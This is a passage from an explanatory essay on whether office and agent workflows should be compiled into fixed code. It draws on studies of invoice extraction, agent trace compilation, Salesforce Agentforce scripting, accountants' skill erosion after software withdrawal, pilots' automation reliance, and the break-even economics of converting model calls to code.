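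This works only if the records include whatever the clerks based their decisions on. If the clerks listened for hesitation in the customer's voice and the shop kept no recordings, the model cannot learn that rule. The clerks' recorded decisions may also have been wrong.

### Function calls and invoices

Trooskens and colleagues tested how much of two very different kinds of work can be written as rules. The easier kind consisted of 400 function-calling tasks from a public benchmark, each with one clear answer. In each task, software receives a request in ordinary language, such as "convert 200 euros to dollars", and has to choose the right function and fill in its inputs. A model produced an accurate program for 384 of the tasks, or 96%.

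All 400 programs ran without crashing, but 16 returned wrong values. The researchers caught these errors before use only because they had the correct answers to compare them with. An office would need people who know the work to prepare correct answers for a sample of cases. The repeatability test used identical inputs, so it doesn't show how a program would handle the same request in different words.

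The harder test used 5,680 invoices, many of them poorly scanned, from hundreds of suppliers. The key fields included the invoice number, date and total, and a field counted as right only if it matched exactly.

| Method | Key fields right | Line items right |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns, no model | 20.3% | 59.7% |
| Fixed code with bounded model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Model alone, one call per invoice | 80.0% | 74.5% |

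A fixed pattern looks for text of a certain shape, such as the word "Total" followed by a number. On the key fields, patterns scored 59.7 percentage points lower than the code that could call a model. (Trooskens and colleagues describe this as an 80-point gap, which does not match their results.) The patterns did worst on customer names (10.1% right) and currency amounts (9.2%). An invoice may show a subtotal, a tax amount, a deposit and a balance due, and suppliers label them differently, so a pattern that finds the right amount on one layout may pick the wrong one on another.

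The 20.3% score comes from one attempt to cover hundreds of suppliers at once, so it doesn't show the most that rules can do. A company with a dozen regular suppliers could write patterns for each layout and would probably do much better. Companies are also often better able to change the work than to write cleverer rules for it. The same company could require its suppliers to send invoices as structured data, with every field already labelled, so that nothing needs interpreting.

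Adding fixed code around the model helped with line items but made no difference to the key fields, where both methods got one field in five wrong. The code can check that a date field contains a date, but it cannot detect a correctly formatted value that is false, as Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge. They also call specifying a workflow accurately a "fundamental" problem, since the system can only compile what somebody has described.

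Five of the nine authors work at XY.AI Labs, a company in this business, and no independent group has repeated the tests yet. But a company trying to sell the complete removal of the model would be unlikely to report that pure rules scored poorly.

### Telling procedure from habit

A recorded procedure also contains many unnecessary steps. *TraceCompiler* examined agents' traces from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that researchers use to test agents. Across 56 kinds of recurring task, typically about half the calls to the apps either looked up documentation or exactly repeated an earlier call. The order of the remaining steps may also be accidental, because an agent that does two unrelated things has to do one of them first.

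When deciding which steps belong together, TraceCompiler treats one step as dependent on an earlier one only if the later step uses a value that could have come from the earlier step alone. It must therefore rule out the user's request, the agent's background information, default settings and every other earlier step as sources of that value. If another source is possible, it marks the link as "suspected" and does not use it to set the order of the steps.

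Suppose a refund agent opens an order, reads the returns policy and then issues a credit to payment reference 8841. If that number appears only in the order record, the agent must open the order before it can issue the credit. But if the customer also typed the number in a message, the agent could have found it there, so opening the order may not have been necessary.

The credit contains nothing from the policy page, so the rule does not link the two, even though the agent may have decided to pay because of the policy. *AgentPRO* (Ren and Wang, 2026) distinguishes between a value needed to carry out a step and an observation needed to decide on it. Its system keeps the model and removes some of its unnecessary calls. The system was tested on 115 tasks, chosen because an agent had already completed them once, and it completed 110.

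A trace usually shows which values a step used, but often not which facts the agent weighed before choosing that step. TraceCompiler can label a step as required by policy and keep it. The model that does the compiling assigns this label, so a person who knows the policy still has to check it.

The researchers also tested a simple program that applied part of the rule to artificial travel-planning dialogues with 15,775 known dependencies. When the program accepted only links with a single possible source, all its links were correct, but it found just 7% of the known dependencies. When it could choose the most recent of several possible sources, it found 94% of them, and 93% of its links were correct. Assuming that each step depends on the previous step gave links that were correct 58% of the time.

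Most of the accuracy therefore came from a sensible guess about recency, as *TraceCompiler* acknowledges, and little came from ruling out other sources. In a single run, a language model applying the full rule got 248 of 250 links right. The researchers did not release the individual answers, so nobody can check the result.

### A money request and a playlist

The researchers tried the whole method on a task in which an agent requests money from someone through the payment app Venmo. The agent made 34 calls in three recorded runs, while the compiled workflow needed 11. The workflow left one decision to a model, because the agent had found the recipient among the user's Venmo friends in two runs and in the phone's contacts in the third, and nothing in the traces explained the difference.

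The researchers then limited the workflow to what two of the runs had shown and tested it on the third, repeating this for each of the three runs with seven tests each time. It passed every test for two of the runs and one of seven for the other, or 15 of 21 in total. In the failed case, the recipient was only in the phone's contacts, whereas in both of the runs the workflow could draw on, the recipient had been found among Venmo friends. The workflow stopped without requesting any money, as a payment program should when it can't find the recipient.

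The score is weaker evidence for automatic compilation than it seems. The researchers had no software to run the compiled workflow, so they translated it into program calls by hand. They also wrote the rules that replaced the model's one remaining decision, and those rules suit only this task. They compiled two of the 56 kinds of task and do not report how many of the others would work.

At first, they also wrongly concluded from the traces that the workflow needed two ways of finding the recipient, because the runs included both. When they ran it, the phone's contacts were enough in all three cases. Records of human work can mislead in the same way. If clerks always phone a customer before refusing a claim, the log cannot show whether the call is necessary or just a habit.

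TraceCompiler did not produce a program for the second task, in which the agent had used the songs on a to-do list to change a Spotify playlist. The exported log used the same name for adding and removing a song and left out the user's original request, so it did not show whether the songs should be added or removed. A wrong guess would have made the opposite change to the user's library, and the compiler treats such changes as irreversible, so it reported the ambiguity instead.

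This refusal was cautious, but it does not show that the task needs human judgement. Anyone who saw the original request would probably have known what the user wanted, and a more complete log might have let the compiler finish. Before a company concludes that a job depends on tacit knowledge, it should check whether it failed to record the deciding fact.

Maintenance is still a problem, as it was for the expert systems. TraceCompiler does not yet monitor the apps for changes after it compiles a workflow, and nobody has measured how long its workflows keep working.

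### Fixed steps with judgement inside them

Companies that use agents mostly decide the order of the steps themselves. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents and a survey of people working on 86 others, all in use or in pilots. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had set the workflow in advance. For example, one agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated test environment.

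In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The interviewed teams attributed these limits partly to the agents' unpredictable planning, the complexity of the problems and the time that extra steps take.

A process can have a fixed order of steps without having rules for how to do each one. The insurance agent always reviews medical necessity second, but how it does so is up to the model. Even checking the results was hard to reduce to rules. Among the teams that described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on people and only 42% used rule-based checks. Pan and colleagues suggest that customer support, personnel and compliance work needs expertise that simple checks cannot capture.

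The survey cannot show how much work could be written as rules, because it covered only agents. It would have excluded a company that had replaced its agent with ordinary code or had never needed a model. The researchers also found many participants through their own professional networks. They finished collecting data in November 2025, and teams may give models more freedom as the models become more reliable.

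### Salesforce writes scripts for its agents

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, has built the division between code and model into its product. Its Agentforce agents used to rely on a model for every decision. According to Salesforce's guide for software architects, the same request could therefore take different routes, and customers could not prove to an auditor that an agent had followed a set process. In the new version, available since February 2026, developers write a script that combines fixed logic with instructions for the model. In the guide, Salesforce tells them to use code for any decision that code can express, and to leave judgement, interpretation and conversation to the model.

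In the guide's example of a bank transfer, the agent asks for the two accounts and the amount, and code then checks that all three are present and that the amount is within the bank's limit. Until the checks pass, the platform hides the transfer function from the model, so the model cannot make the transfer, whatever the customer types.

If the amount is too high, the model gives the customer the options of transferring the maximum, splitting the payment into several transfers or contacting support. Splitting the payment is harmless if the limit exists for technical reasons, but it defeats a limit meant to slow down fraud. The script enforces the limit correctly in both cases, but only someone who knows why the bank set it can judge whether the model should suggest splitting the payment.

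Reporters outside the company have confirmed the change of direction. In October 2025, Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* described the scripting language as a way to get more control. The Information then reported that executives were telling customers Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* relays one executive's reasons, which were the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. According to Longport's summary of the same report, a model given more than eight instructions began to leave some out.

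Salesforce disputes that it has lost trust in the models. In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, the company's AI executive Madhav Thattai told Morgan that the change was about control and that 90% consistency was not acceptable in finance or healthcare. His example was the recruitment company Adecco, where a model talks to job applicants but qualifying them has to follow exact steps. He also told TechTarget, in *Salesforce Agentforce head discusses future of AI agents*, that models make more mistakes as their instructions become more complicated. Both accounts describe models that do not reliably follow long procedures.

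LeMagIT's *TDX 2026* (2026) reports that customers wanted finer control over their agents. About 23,000 had adopted Agentforce, and executives said in February that more than 4,000 had at least one agent in production. None of this coverage compares error rates before and after the scripts were introduced, so it is evidence of what customers asked for but offers little evidence of how well the scripts work.

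Salesforce's own engineers met the same problem when they tried to cut wasted computing power. According to FORSMILE's *SalesforceのインフラAIエージェント* (2026), a Japanese account of the company's engineering blog, 86% of the software containers on Salesforce's platform used less than a fifth of the processor capacity they had requested. The settings were spread across several systems that could override one another, so even human engineers had to investigate to find out which value applied.

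The engineers first added an instruction to the prompt for every exception, until it resembled software written in English, but it was no more reliable. Dividing the work among several agents did not help either, because the same inputs still produced different plans. In the final design, an agent investigates the settings, a conventional mathematical solver calculates the best values, another agent writes the change and automatic tests check it. FORSMILE points out that Salesforce gives no figures for the savings or the improvement in reliability.

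The solver suited the calculation because the goal and constraints were clear once the agent had found the settings. Finding the settings was different in each case, so the engineers left that to AI.

### Sorting the work

Nobody has measured what share of office work could be written as rules, but a company can sort its own work. Trooskens and colleagues recommend fixed code where every step has a clearly defined answer, code with bounded model calls where the sequence is clear but some steps need interpretation, and an agent where the sequence has to be discovered. They expect most real workflows to need code with bounded model calls.

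An organisation can test a written procedure by giving it to a capable person who has never done the job, along with the recorded facts of some old cases that weren't used to write it. The person decides the cases without help from experts, and the organisation compares their decisions with those of experienced staff.

| | Fully codifiable | Mixed | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens in the test | The newcomer finishes every case and reaches the right decisions | The newcomer knows what to do next but gets stuck, or goes wrong, at certain steps | The newcomer doesn't know what to do next |
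| Example from a shop | Comparing a purchase date with the refund window | Working out from a customer's letter whether an item was a gift, then applying the gift rule | Finding out why returns of one product have suddenly doubled |
| Suitable method | Fixed code | Fixed code, with a model or a person at the difficult steps | An agent or a person |

The newcomer has to follow the written rule without using common sense, which a program doesn't have. The sample also needs unusual cases, because the insurance program that had no field for a recent heart attack would have passed a test made up only of ordinary patients. When the newcomer and the experts disagree, someone has to find out why, because the experts may have been inconsistent and the rule may be right.

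The share of work that can be written as rules can also change. With structured invoices, fixed code could handle most of the invoice work, but it could handle less if a new supplier sent handwritten bills. At Microsoft, fixed procedures took over about 45% of runs within eight months, and that share depended partly on how often the same faults came back.

An organisation can even codify a judgement that nobody can explain, if it is willing to change the policy. The shop could pay every claim under £20 without reading it. It would lose some money to false claims but would no longer need to write down how an experienced clerk recognises one.

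## Does fixed code keep people more skilled than AI does?

If people lose skill because they stop doing the work, it may matter little whether an AI model or fixed code does it instead. A shop that has written its refund rules as code no longer needs a model to settle ordinary disputes, but its clerks don't settle them either. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a Finnish company that withdrew a program its accountants had relied on for years.

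### The accountants who lost their software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and returned to it with more interviews in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The company, which they call AccComp to hide its identity, has nearly 1,000 employees. One of its units does the accounts of other organisations, including energy companies with a lot of expensive equipment.

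Fixed assets are things a business uses for years, such as buildings, cars and machinery. Accountants spread their cost over those years, which is called depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation figures in a company's accounts can differ from those in its tax return, and the accountant must track the difference. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules allow 25% of the remaining value each year. The total difference is €15,000 after one year and €23,750 after two. If nobody records it, the books stop matching, and the cause becomes harder to trace with each year and machine.

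AccComp's accountants did much of this work by hand until 2008, when the company bought a specialised program. An accountant entered an asset's price and depreciation method. The program then calculated the depreciation for the accounts and for tax, allocated the difference between them, and filled in a copy of the official tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The supplier updated the program when the law changed.

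This was conventional software. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call it "cognitive automation", but they use that term for both rule-based systems and systems that learn, and all the tasks they describe are the kind of work that fixed rules can do. The software was also very reliable. One accountant with long experience of fixed assets said that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

In 2015, managers replaced the program and the company's general accounting system with a single standard platform, which had no functions specific to fixed assets. They didn't realise how much the old program had done, and the accountants couldn't tell them because they didn't know all of its steps either. One accountant recalled that the company had rejected what people called a "luxury feature" of the new system, which turned out to be the function for allocating the depreciation differences.

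Nobody allocated them by hand either. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match. AccComp had to pay the old program's supplier to trace the missing figures, and one accountant said the company would otherwise have faced sanctions. The employee responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge of the rules up to date had disliked the decision and left soon after.

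### Two years of relearning

The accountants could still open old client files in an offline version of the program. They exported its forms to Excel and worked backwards from the figures to the calculations, which solved some of the simpler cases. They also studied the program's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. The company held workshops on example cases and sent the accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, this time making attendance compulsory. They wrote new manuals as they learned, and by mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

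At least one accountant had no manual skill to recover, because she had never managed fixed assets before the company bought the program. She then worked for years without learning to do it manually, and nobody noticed until the program was gone.

The accounting manager was frustrated by the withdrawal but called it "a good return to the roots", because people now had to understand the figures. But he did not want to keep the work manual, because profit margins in outsourced accounting were too thin. AccComp later tried to automate the more repetitive steps again on the new platform.

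The case is persuasive evidence of what the staff could not do in 2015, because real accounts went wrong, but weaker evidence of how much they had forgotten. Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss of skill themselves, and the researchers relied on their memories rather than on tests. How long the company used the program is also unclear. According to the 2018 paper it was over a decade, but the later paper dates the program's introduction to 2008, which makes it seven years. The researchers had no similar group of accountants who had used AI, so the case cannot show whether AI would have done more damage or less.

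### How reliance fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a diagram of causal loops, based on a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". For example, someone who drinks coffee to make up for poor sleep feels better at once, and so has less reason to fix the sleep. At AccComp, accountants could reduce the burden of fixed-asset work by getting better at it, which took years of careful practice, or by using the program, which helped immediately.

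The more people used the program, the more they assumed that all was well. They stopped following its steps, stopped keeping up with changes in the law and stopped checking its reports before sending them to the tax office. As their skills declined, doing the task by hand became harder, which made the program even more attractive.

Managers went through a similar cycle. The program freed the accountants for other work, so the unit performed better and nobody saw a reason to spend time preserving skills. Only one employee had to attend outside training and then teach the rest in internal sessions. Another accountant recalled often not paying attention in those sessions because the program would handle any change in the law.

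The loops plausibly explain how a loss of skill can stay hidden while the software works, but they are an interpretation of interviews, and nobody measured how strong each effect was. The researchers showed the diagram to four people at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing, but this supports its plausibility more than its accuracy.

If the diagram is right, fixed code might be worse for skill than AI in one respect. The accountants relied on the program so heavily partly because it rarely failed. A model that makes occasional mistakes gives its users a reason to keep thinking about the work, and the recruiters with the less accurate AI aid read applications more carefully. A company would be foolish to choose an unreliable system for this reason, but if it replaces an erratic model with dependable code, it should expect its staff to pay less attention.

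### What Bainbridge expected of automated plants

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), more than thirty years before AccComp withdrew its program. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, where control systems ran the process and human operators took over when something went wrong.

She argues that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator no longer does the easy parts of the job, which used to provide practice for the hard ones. When the operator has to take over, something unusual is probably happening, so they need more skill than normal, even though they have lost some through lack of practice.

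Bainbridge doubted that instruction alone could solve this. She argued that people develop the knowledge they need for unusual situations only by using it and seeing the results, and that without practice they understand and remember little of what they learn in a classroom. She also worried that later operators of automated plants would lack the skills that the first operators had from running them by hand. AccComp had both kinds of employee, and the accountants who arrived around the time of the program had shallower knowledge of fixed assets.

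Written procedures do not remove the problem either, because they cannot cover every possibility. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence to fill the gaps. She described automation as a solution that worsens the problem it is meant to solve, and *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends that idea to training and procedures.

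She recommended a short period of manual control in each shift or, if that was impractical, practice on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. The paper is an argument based on earlier research and does not measure how quickly operators lose their skills. But it applies directly to codified office work, since the systems it describes followed fixed rules.

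### Pilots without their computers

Research on airline pilots gives a better idea of which skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a NASA simulator. Their automation was conventional too, including an autopilot and a flight management computer that follows a route the crew has entered.

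Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director switched off, but their basic control of the aircraft held up well. On arrivals flown this way, they stayed on course in 47 of 48 assignments. They strayed from the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 7 of 48, compared with 4 on autopilot, and from the assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in 5, compared with 1. These differences were not statistically significant, although a test of 16 people could easily miss a modest decline.

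The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental tasks a computer usually handles than with hand-flying. They had to navigate by radio beacons, tuning in each one and working out where they were and what came next. All had learned this in training, but none still practised it. They missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet. The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that normally identify faulty instruments, to see whether the pilots would recognise the faults themselves.

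Casner told Inside Science, a science news service, that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". How well the pilots did this was related to how much their minds wandered when the automation was on. They reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew without the autopilot or flight director.

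Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not show how well the same people would have navigated years earlier. But their results fit a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill but became significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

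The good news about hand-flying applies little to office staff, because manual fixed-asset accounting relies almost entirely on the kinds of skills that faded, such as remembering the steps, knowing which are complete and recognising a figure that can't be right. Pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. People can do that only if they can see how the automation works, which is easier with fixed code than with a model.

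### Rules that people can read

Supporters of codifying can reply that AccComp's situation differed from what they propose, because a supplier owned the program and held most of the expertise behind it. A company that owns its rules can print them, teach them and set exercises with known answers. With the insurance rules that Trooskens and colleagues describe, for example, a trainer could invent ten patients, ask a new employee to decide each case, and point to the exact condition behind any mistake.

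This is harder to do with a model. A trainer can ask it to explain a decision, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer. The trainee also can't practise the model's method, because nobody has written it down.

The recovery at AccComp supports this reply. A fixed program applies the same formula to every similar asset, so when the accountants' spreadsheet gave a different depreciation figure from the old files, they knew they had misunderstood something. If a model had produced the old figures, the accountants could not have been sure whether the error was theirs or the model's.

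But the same accountants had been able to study the program's logic for years. Pressing F1 displayed the steps behind an action, and one accountant described the manual as "really clear". They hardly used the F1 function, and their team leader later said they should have used it more. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that the explanations may even have increased reliance, because the accountants knew they could look things up when needed. Readable rules let employees learn, but employees with other work to finish also need a reason to do so, such as an employer that encourages regular unaided practice, as some airlines do.

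### Naur's objection

In his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers develop, which he called a theory. Someone with this theory can explain how the program relates to the world it serves, why each part is the way it is, and how best to change it. Naur did not think that people could fully gain this understanding by reading the code and documentation.

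One of his examples was a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. A second group of programmers set out to extend it, with full documentation and personal advice from the people who had written it. The second group still proposed additions that would have ruined the compiler's design, and overlooked features that the documentation discussed at length. The original group saw the problems immediately and found simple solutions that used the existing structure.

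The shop's refund code has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It may allow customers 60 days to return a gift but include no record of why that limit was chosen. A new manager who wants to cut costs might reduce it to 45 days, which looks generous beside the usual 30. A customer who bought a present on 5 November and returned it on 27 December would then be seven days too late. An experienced clerk would have foreseen this, because customers return unwanted Christmas presents every year.

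Naur's view poses a particular problem for procedures that a model has extracted from records. If the model found the 60-day pattern and wrote the code, the shop may never have had a programmer who understood the reason for the pattern. The clerks might understand it, but they will eventually leave.

However, Naur was writing about large programs, and most office rules are much simpler than a compiler. Trooskens and colleagues limit the model to writing functions of 20 to 50 lines inside templates that people have already tested. A competent reader could probably work out what such a function does in an hour and ask the clerks about anything that seems arbitrary. That is a good reason to ask them while the function is being built, and to write their answers beside the rules.

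### Is AI-written code harder to read?

Short code can still be hard to follow. Trooskens and colleagues report that their generated programs had an average cyclomatic complexity of 23.8, compared with 8 for human code. *Combinatorial Optimization for All* (2025), a study of AI-assisted programming, defines this measure as the number of independent paths through a program. For most code, it equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one:

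complexity = decisions + 1

A refund program that checks whether an item was a gift and whether the customer is within the time limit contains two decisions and scores 3. A score of 8 means seven decisions, and an average of 23.8 means almost 23. If that average applies to single functions of 20 to 50 lines, a reader would find a decision at least every two or three lines. Someone rehearsing the procedure by hand would have about three times as many paths to learn at 23.8 as at 8.

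This is a warning rather than a firm result, because Trooskens and colleagues mention the comparison in only one sentence and do not say which human code they used or whether it did the same jobs. They attribute the high score to long lists of alternatives, which can be easy to read. For example, a program that looks up the refund window for each of 23 countries may score about 24, but a clerk could read it like a table.

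Other studies do not find that AI code branches more. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that AI code in three programming languages was about half as long as human code and had fewer branches. In *Combinatorial Optimization for All*, programs that several models had revised averaged between 5.6 and 7.5, close to the originals.

Simpler code is not always better, though. *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful* (2024) found that code from GPT-4o, a model of that period, was less complex in total than human code because it was shorter and lacked defensive checks. Relative to its length, the human code was less complex. Staff could easily learn a short program without those checks, but they would be learning an incomplete procedure.

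This problem is manageable because companies can measure the complexity of their code and send back anything over a set limit. But the measure doesn't show whether the code explains the reasons for its rules, which matters more for Naur's objection.

### Record, ability and judgement

Codifying a process may preserve the record of the procedure, the ability to do it by hand, and the judgement needed to change it. An organisation can easily keep one of these and lose the others.

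| | After a move to fixed code | With a model on every case |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the procedure | Complete for the cases it covers, if the organisation can read the code, but often without reasons | Instructions and past decisions, from which people have to infer the rules |
| Ability to do it by hand | Likely to fade without practice, but staff have an exact procedure to relearn | Likely to fade without practice, with no exact procedure to relearn |
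| Judgement to change it | Depends on people who still handle unusual cases and revise the rules | Depends on people who still handle unusual cases and question the model |

Fixed code's clearest advantage is that it leaves a record of how the work is done, but that record is useful only if people know what is in it. AccComp's accountants did not know that depreciation differences had to be allocated, so they had no reason to look up how to do it.

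The ability to do the work by hand faded at AccComp despite the fixed rules, but staff rebuilt much of it in about two years with courses, consultants and old files. A clerk could relearn a short refund policy far sooner. An organisation that can wait for staff to relearn the work, as a hospital or an airline usually can't, may reasonably let the ability lapse, provided that it keeps a record of how the work is done and occasionally checks that someone can still follow it.

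Judgement is the hardest skill to preserve, because people need it for cases the procedure does not cover. While AccComp used the program, the supplier decided how each change in the law should affect the calculations. The accountants remained legally responsible for the reports but no longer had to interpret the rules. After the crisis, the company tried to build this knowledge across the whole team, with the team leader as a last resort.

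An organisation can test staff's judgement by proposing a change and asking them what effects it would have. At the shop, a manager could ask which rule would have to change to set a 45-day gift limit, and which customers would lose out. Finding the right line of code shows that the record is readable, but a clerk who also mentions the effect on Christmas gifts understands the policy well enough to help change it.

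## Does the conversion pay?

A company that converts a process to code pays once to build the program and then saves a little on every case. The break-even volume is the number of cases at which the savings have covered the cost of building:

break-even volume = build cost / (cost per case with the model − cost per case with the code)

A program that costs $1,000 to build and lowers the cost of a case from 12 cents to 2 cents pays for itself after 10,000 cases.

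Trooskens and colleagues compared token use in a function-calling test. The model used 9,600 tokens to write a program, which then ran without using any. Sending a request straight to the model took 552 tokens, so the program breaks even after about 17 requests. After 1,000 requests, the direct method has used 57 times as many tokens as the program.

Each program has to reach that volume on its own. An organisation that handles fifty kinds of request needs up to fifty programs, and a program for a request that comes up five times a year would take more than three years to save as many tokens as were used to write it.

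The figure of 17 is so low because it leaves out nearly all the cost of building. At the prices that Trooskens and colleagues assume, 9,600 tokens cost less than 75 cents. Someone also has to describe the procedure, prepare correct answers for the tests and review the code. If that takes 30 hours at $100 an hour, building costs about $3,000. Based on their figures, the saving is about 2.1 cents per case, so the break-even volume rises to about 140,000 cases.

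Wrong decisions can easily cost more than tokens do. If a wrongly decided refund costs the shop $20, one extra mistake by the code in every 930 cases cancels a saving of 2.1 cents per case. If the code makes fewer mistakes than the model, the avoided mistakes add to the saving. A company should therefore compare error rates before token bills.

Speed also matters, at least when someone is waiting. The function-calling programs typically answered in 4.5 milliseconds, and the model in two seconds. On invoices, where the code still calls a model, the typical time fell from 6.3 seconds to 2.7. But about a tenth of the invoices needed repeated attempts, which raised the average to 10.3 seconds, and the slowest took three minutes. Trooskens and colleagues give no token count for the invoices, so their results don't show a break-even volume for mixed work.

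### A million cases at the right price

Trooskens and colleagues also estimate that handling a million cases would cost $22,000 a month with the model and $555 with compiled code. Both totals include $500 for infrastructure. They assume that Claude Opus 4.5, the model they used, costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens.

Claude Opus 4.5 actually cost a third of that. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* lists prices of $5 and $25, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds* confirms them. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the higher prices for two older models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

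The table repeats the comparison at different token prices, keeping the number of tokens the same. The last column shows how many cases a month a company would need for the saving to cover $500 of maintenance, which is about five hours of a programmer's time at $100 an hour.

| Price per million tokens, input and output | Model on every case | Fixed code | Cases a month to cover $500 of maintenance |
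|---|---|---|---|
| $15 and $75 (assumed in the original comparison) | $22,000 | $555 | 23,000 |
| $5 and $25 (Opus 4.5 at launch) | $7,667 | $518 | 70,000 |
| $4 and $20 (Opus 5.5) | $6,233 | $515 | 87,000 |
| $0.10 and $0.50 (Haiku 5.5) | $643 | $500 | 3.5 million |

At the launch price of Opus 4.5, the code is about 15 times cheaper, down from 40 times in the original estimate. That is still a large advantage for a company with a million cases a month, but for a shop with 30,000 disputes a month, the savings would no longer cover the maintenance.

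The maintenance figure should include only the upkeep the code needs beyond what using a model would require. A company that uses a model on every case also has to revise the model's instructions, and to test them again when the supplier replaces the model.

The last row most weakens the financial argument for conversion. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5, a small model, for high-volume work such as classification and extraction. At its price, converting a million cases a month to code would save only about $143. Anthropic also halves its prices for work that can wait, which would raise the last figure to 7 million cases. These sums assume that Haiku would be accurate enough and would use as many tokens as Opus 4.5, the only model Trooskens and colleagues tested. But the simplest work, which is the easiest to convert, is also the safest to give to a cheap model.

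Agents offer much larger savings because they use far more tokens. A run of 30,000 tokens, the middle of Malik's range for Microsoft's agents, costs about 31 cents at Opus 5.5's price and with the same mix of input and output as in the function-calling test. Avoiding about 1,600 such runs a month would therefore cover $500 of maintenance. Microsoft's platform handles far more incidents than that, so its fall of more than 70% in agent cost per incident is a substantial saving. The saving may be smaller for agents that read the same material repeatedly, since Anthropic charges only 5% of the normal input price when Opus 5.5 rereads recently stored text.

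### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

Every cut in the price of running models reduces what an existing conversion saves. Trooskens and colleagues say that this cost has fallen roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, each month's saving would be about 83% of the previous month's. A conversion that saved $1,000 in its first month would save less than $6,000 in total, however long the program ran. A company that spent $6,000 on it would never recover the money, whereas at constant prices it would do so in six months.

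List prices have fallen more slowly than that. The input price of Anthropic's Opus models fell from $15 per million tokens for Opus 4.1 to $4 for Opus 5.5, and the more powerful Fable 5.2 costs $8. The newer models are also better, so the price of work of a given quality has probably fallen further than list prices.

Trooskens and colleagues argue that conversion becomes more attractive because companies' use of AI is growing faster than prices are falling. The only source they cite is OpenAI's price list, which has no data on usage. In the newsletter essay *The Great Offloading*, Gravestein also describes rising bills and attributes them to agents and to models that reason at length before answering. Gravestein reports that Uber and similar companies used up their annual AI budgets within months, but gives no spending figures.

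It also describes companies that rank employees by token use, which leads some employees to run agents for no useful purpose. A company can end that waste by abolishing the ranking, without converting anything to code.

A bigger AI bill strengthens the argument for conversion only if the company is handling more cases of the same kind or each case costs more. If the number of refund disputes doubles, a refund program saves twice as much. If the bill rises because the marketing department has started asking for one-off reports, there is no repeated procedure to convert. If the price per token falls by two-thirds while an agent uses three times as many tokens on each dispute, the saving per dispute stays the same. Managers therefore need to know what each process costs per case, not just the company's total AI bill.

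### Skill as insurance

None of these sums includes the value of staff who can do the work themselves. One way to estimate it is to treat skill as insurance. Practice is worth paying for when

chance of needing the skill × loss that the skill would avoid > cost of practice

A refund department might lose $7,500 of output a year by having its clerks settle some disputes unaided. If a serious fault would cost $40,000 more when the clerks are out of practice, the practice pays for itself when the yearly chance of such a fault is above about 19%.

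The $40,000 includes only the money that skill would save. That saving would be small if the clerks could relearn the refund policy from readable code in a morning, and large if they needed two years, as the Finnish accountants did.

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, build a mathematical model on the same idea. AI produces output α when it works and fails with probability π, in which case a worker of skill s takes over. If the firm otherwise leaves the job to the AI, expected output is

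(1 − π)α + πs

An extra unit of skill therefore adds π units of output. The value of skill as a fallback depends only on the chance that the AI fails, not on α, the AI's quality when it works. A firm whose AI produces better work but fails just as often has the same reason to keep its staff skilled.

Greater reliability reduces that reason and also makes the skill harder to keep. In the model, workers maintain their skill only if the firm routes at least this share of the work through them:

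γ / (φπ + γ)

In one example, Singh and colleagues set the speed at which unused skill fades (γ) to 0.3 and the speed of learning (φ) to 0.5. Workers then have to stay involved in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails 5% of the time. Nobody has measured γ or φ in an office, and the result depends on the assumption that people learn partly by stepping in when the AI fails.

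Skill can also pay for itself in daily work by helping staff catch mistakes. If a model settles 100,000 disputes a year and gets 2% wrong, it makes 2,000 errors. Clerks who caught an extra 20% of them would save $8,000 a year at $20 per error, slightly more than the practice costs. That 20% is a guess, and practice alone may achieve less because it does not prevent complacency.

### How a sensible firm can lose its skill

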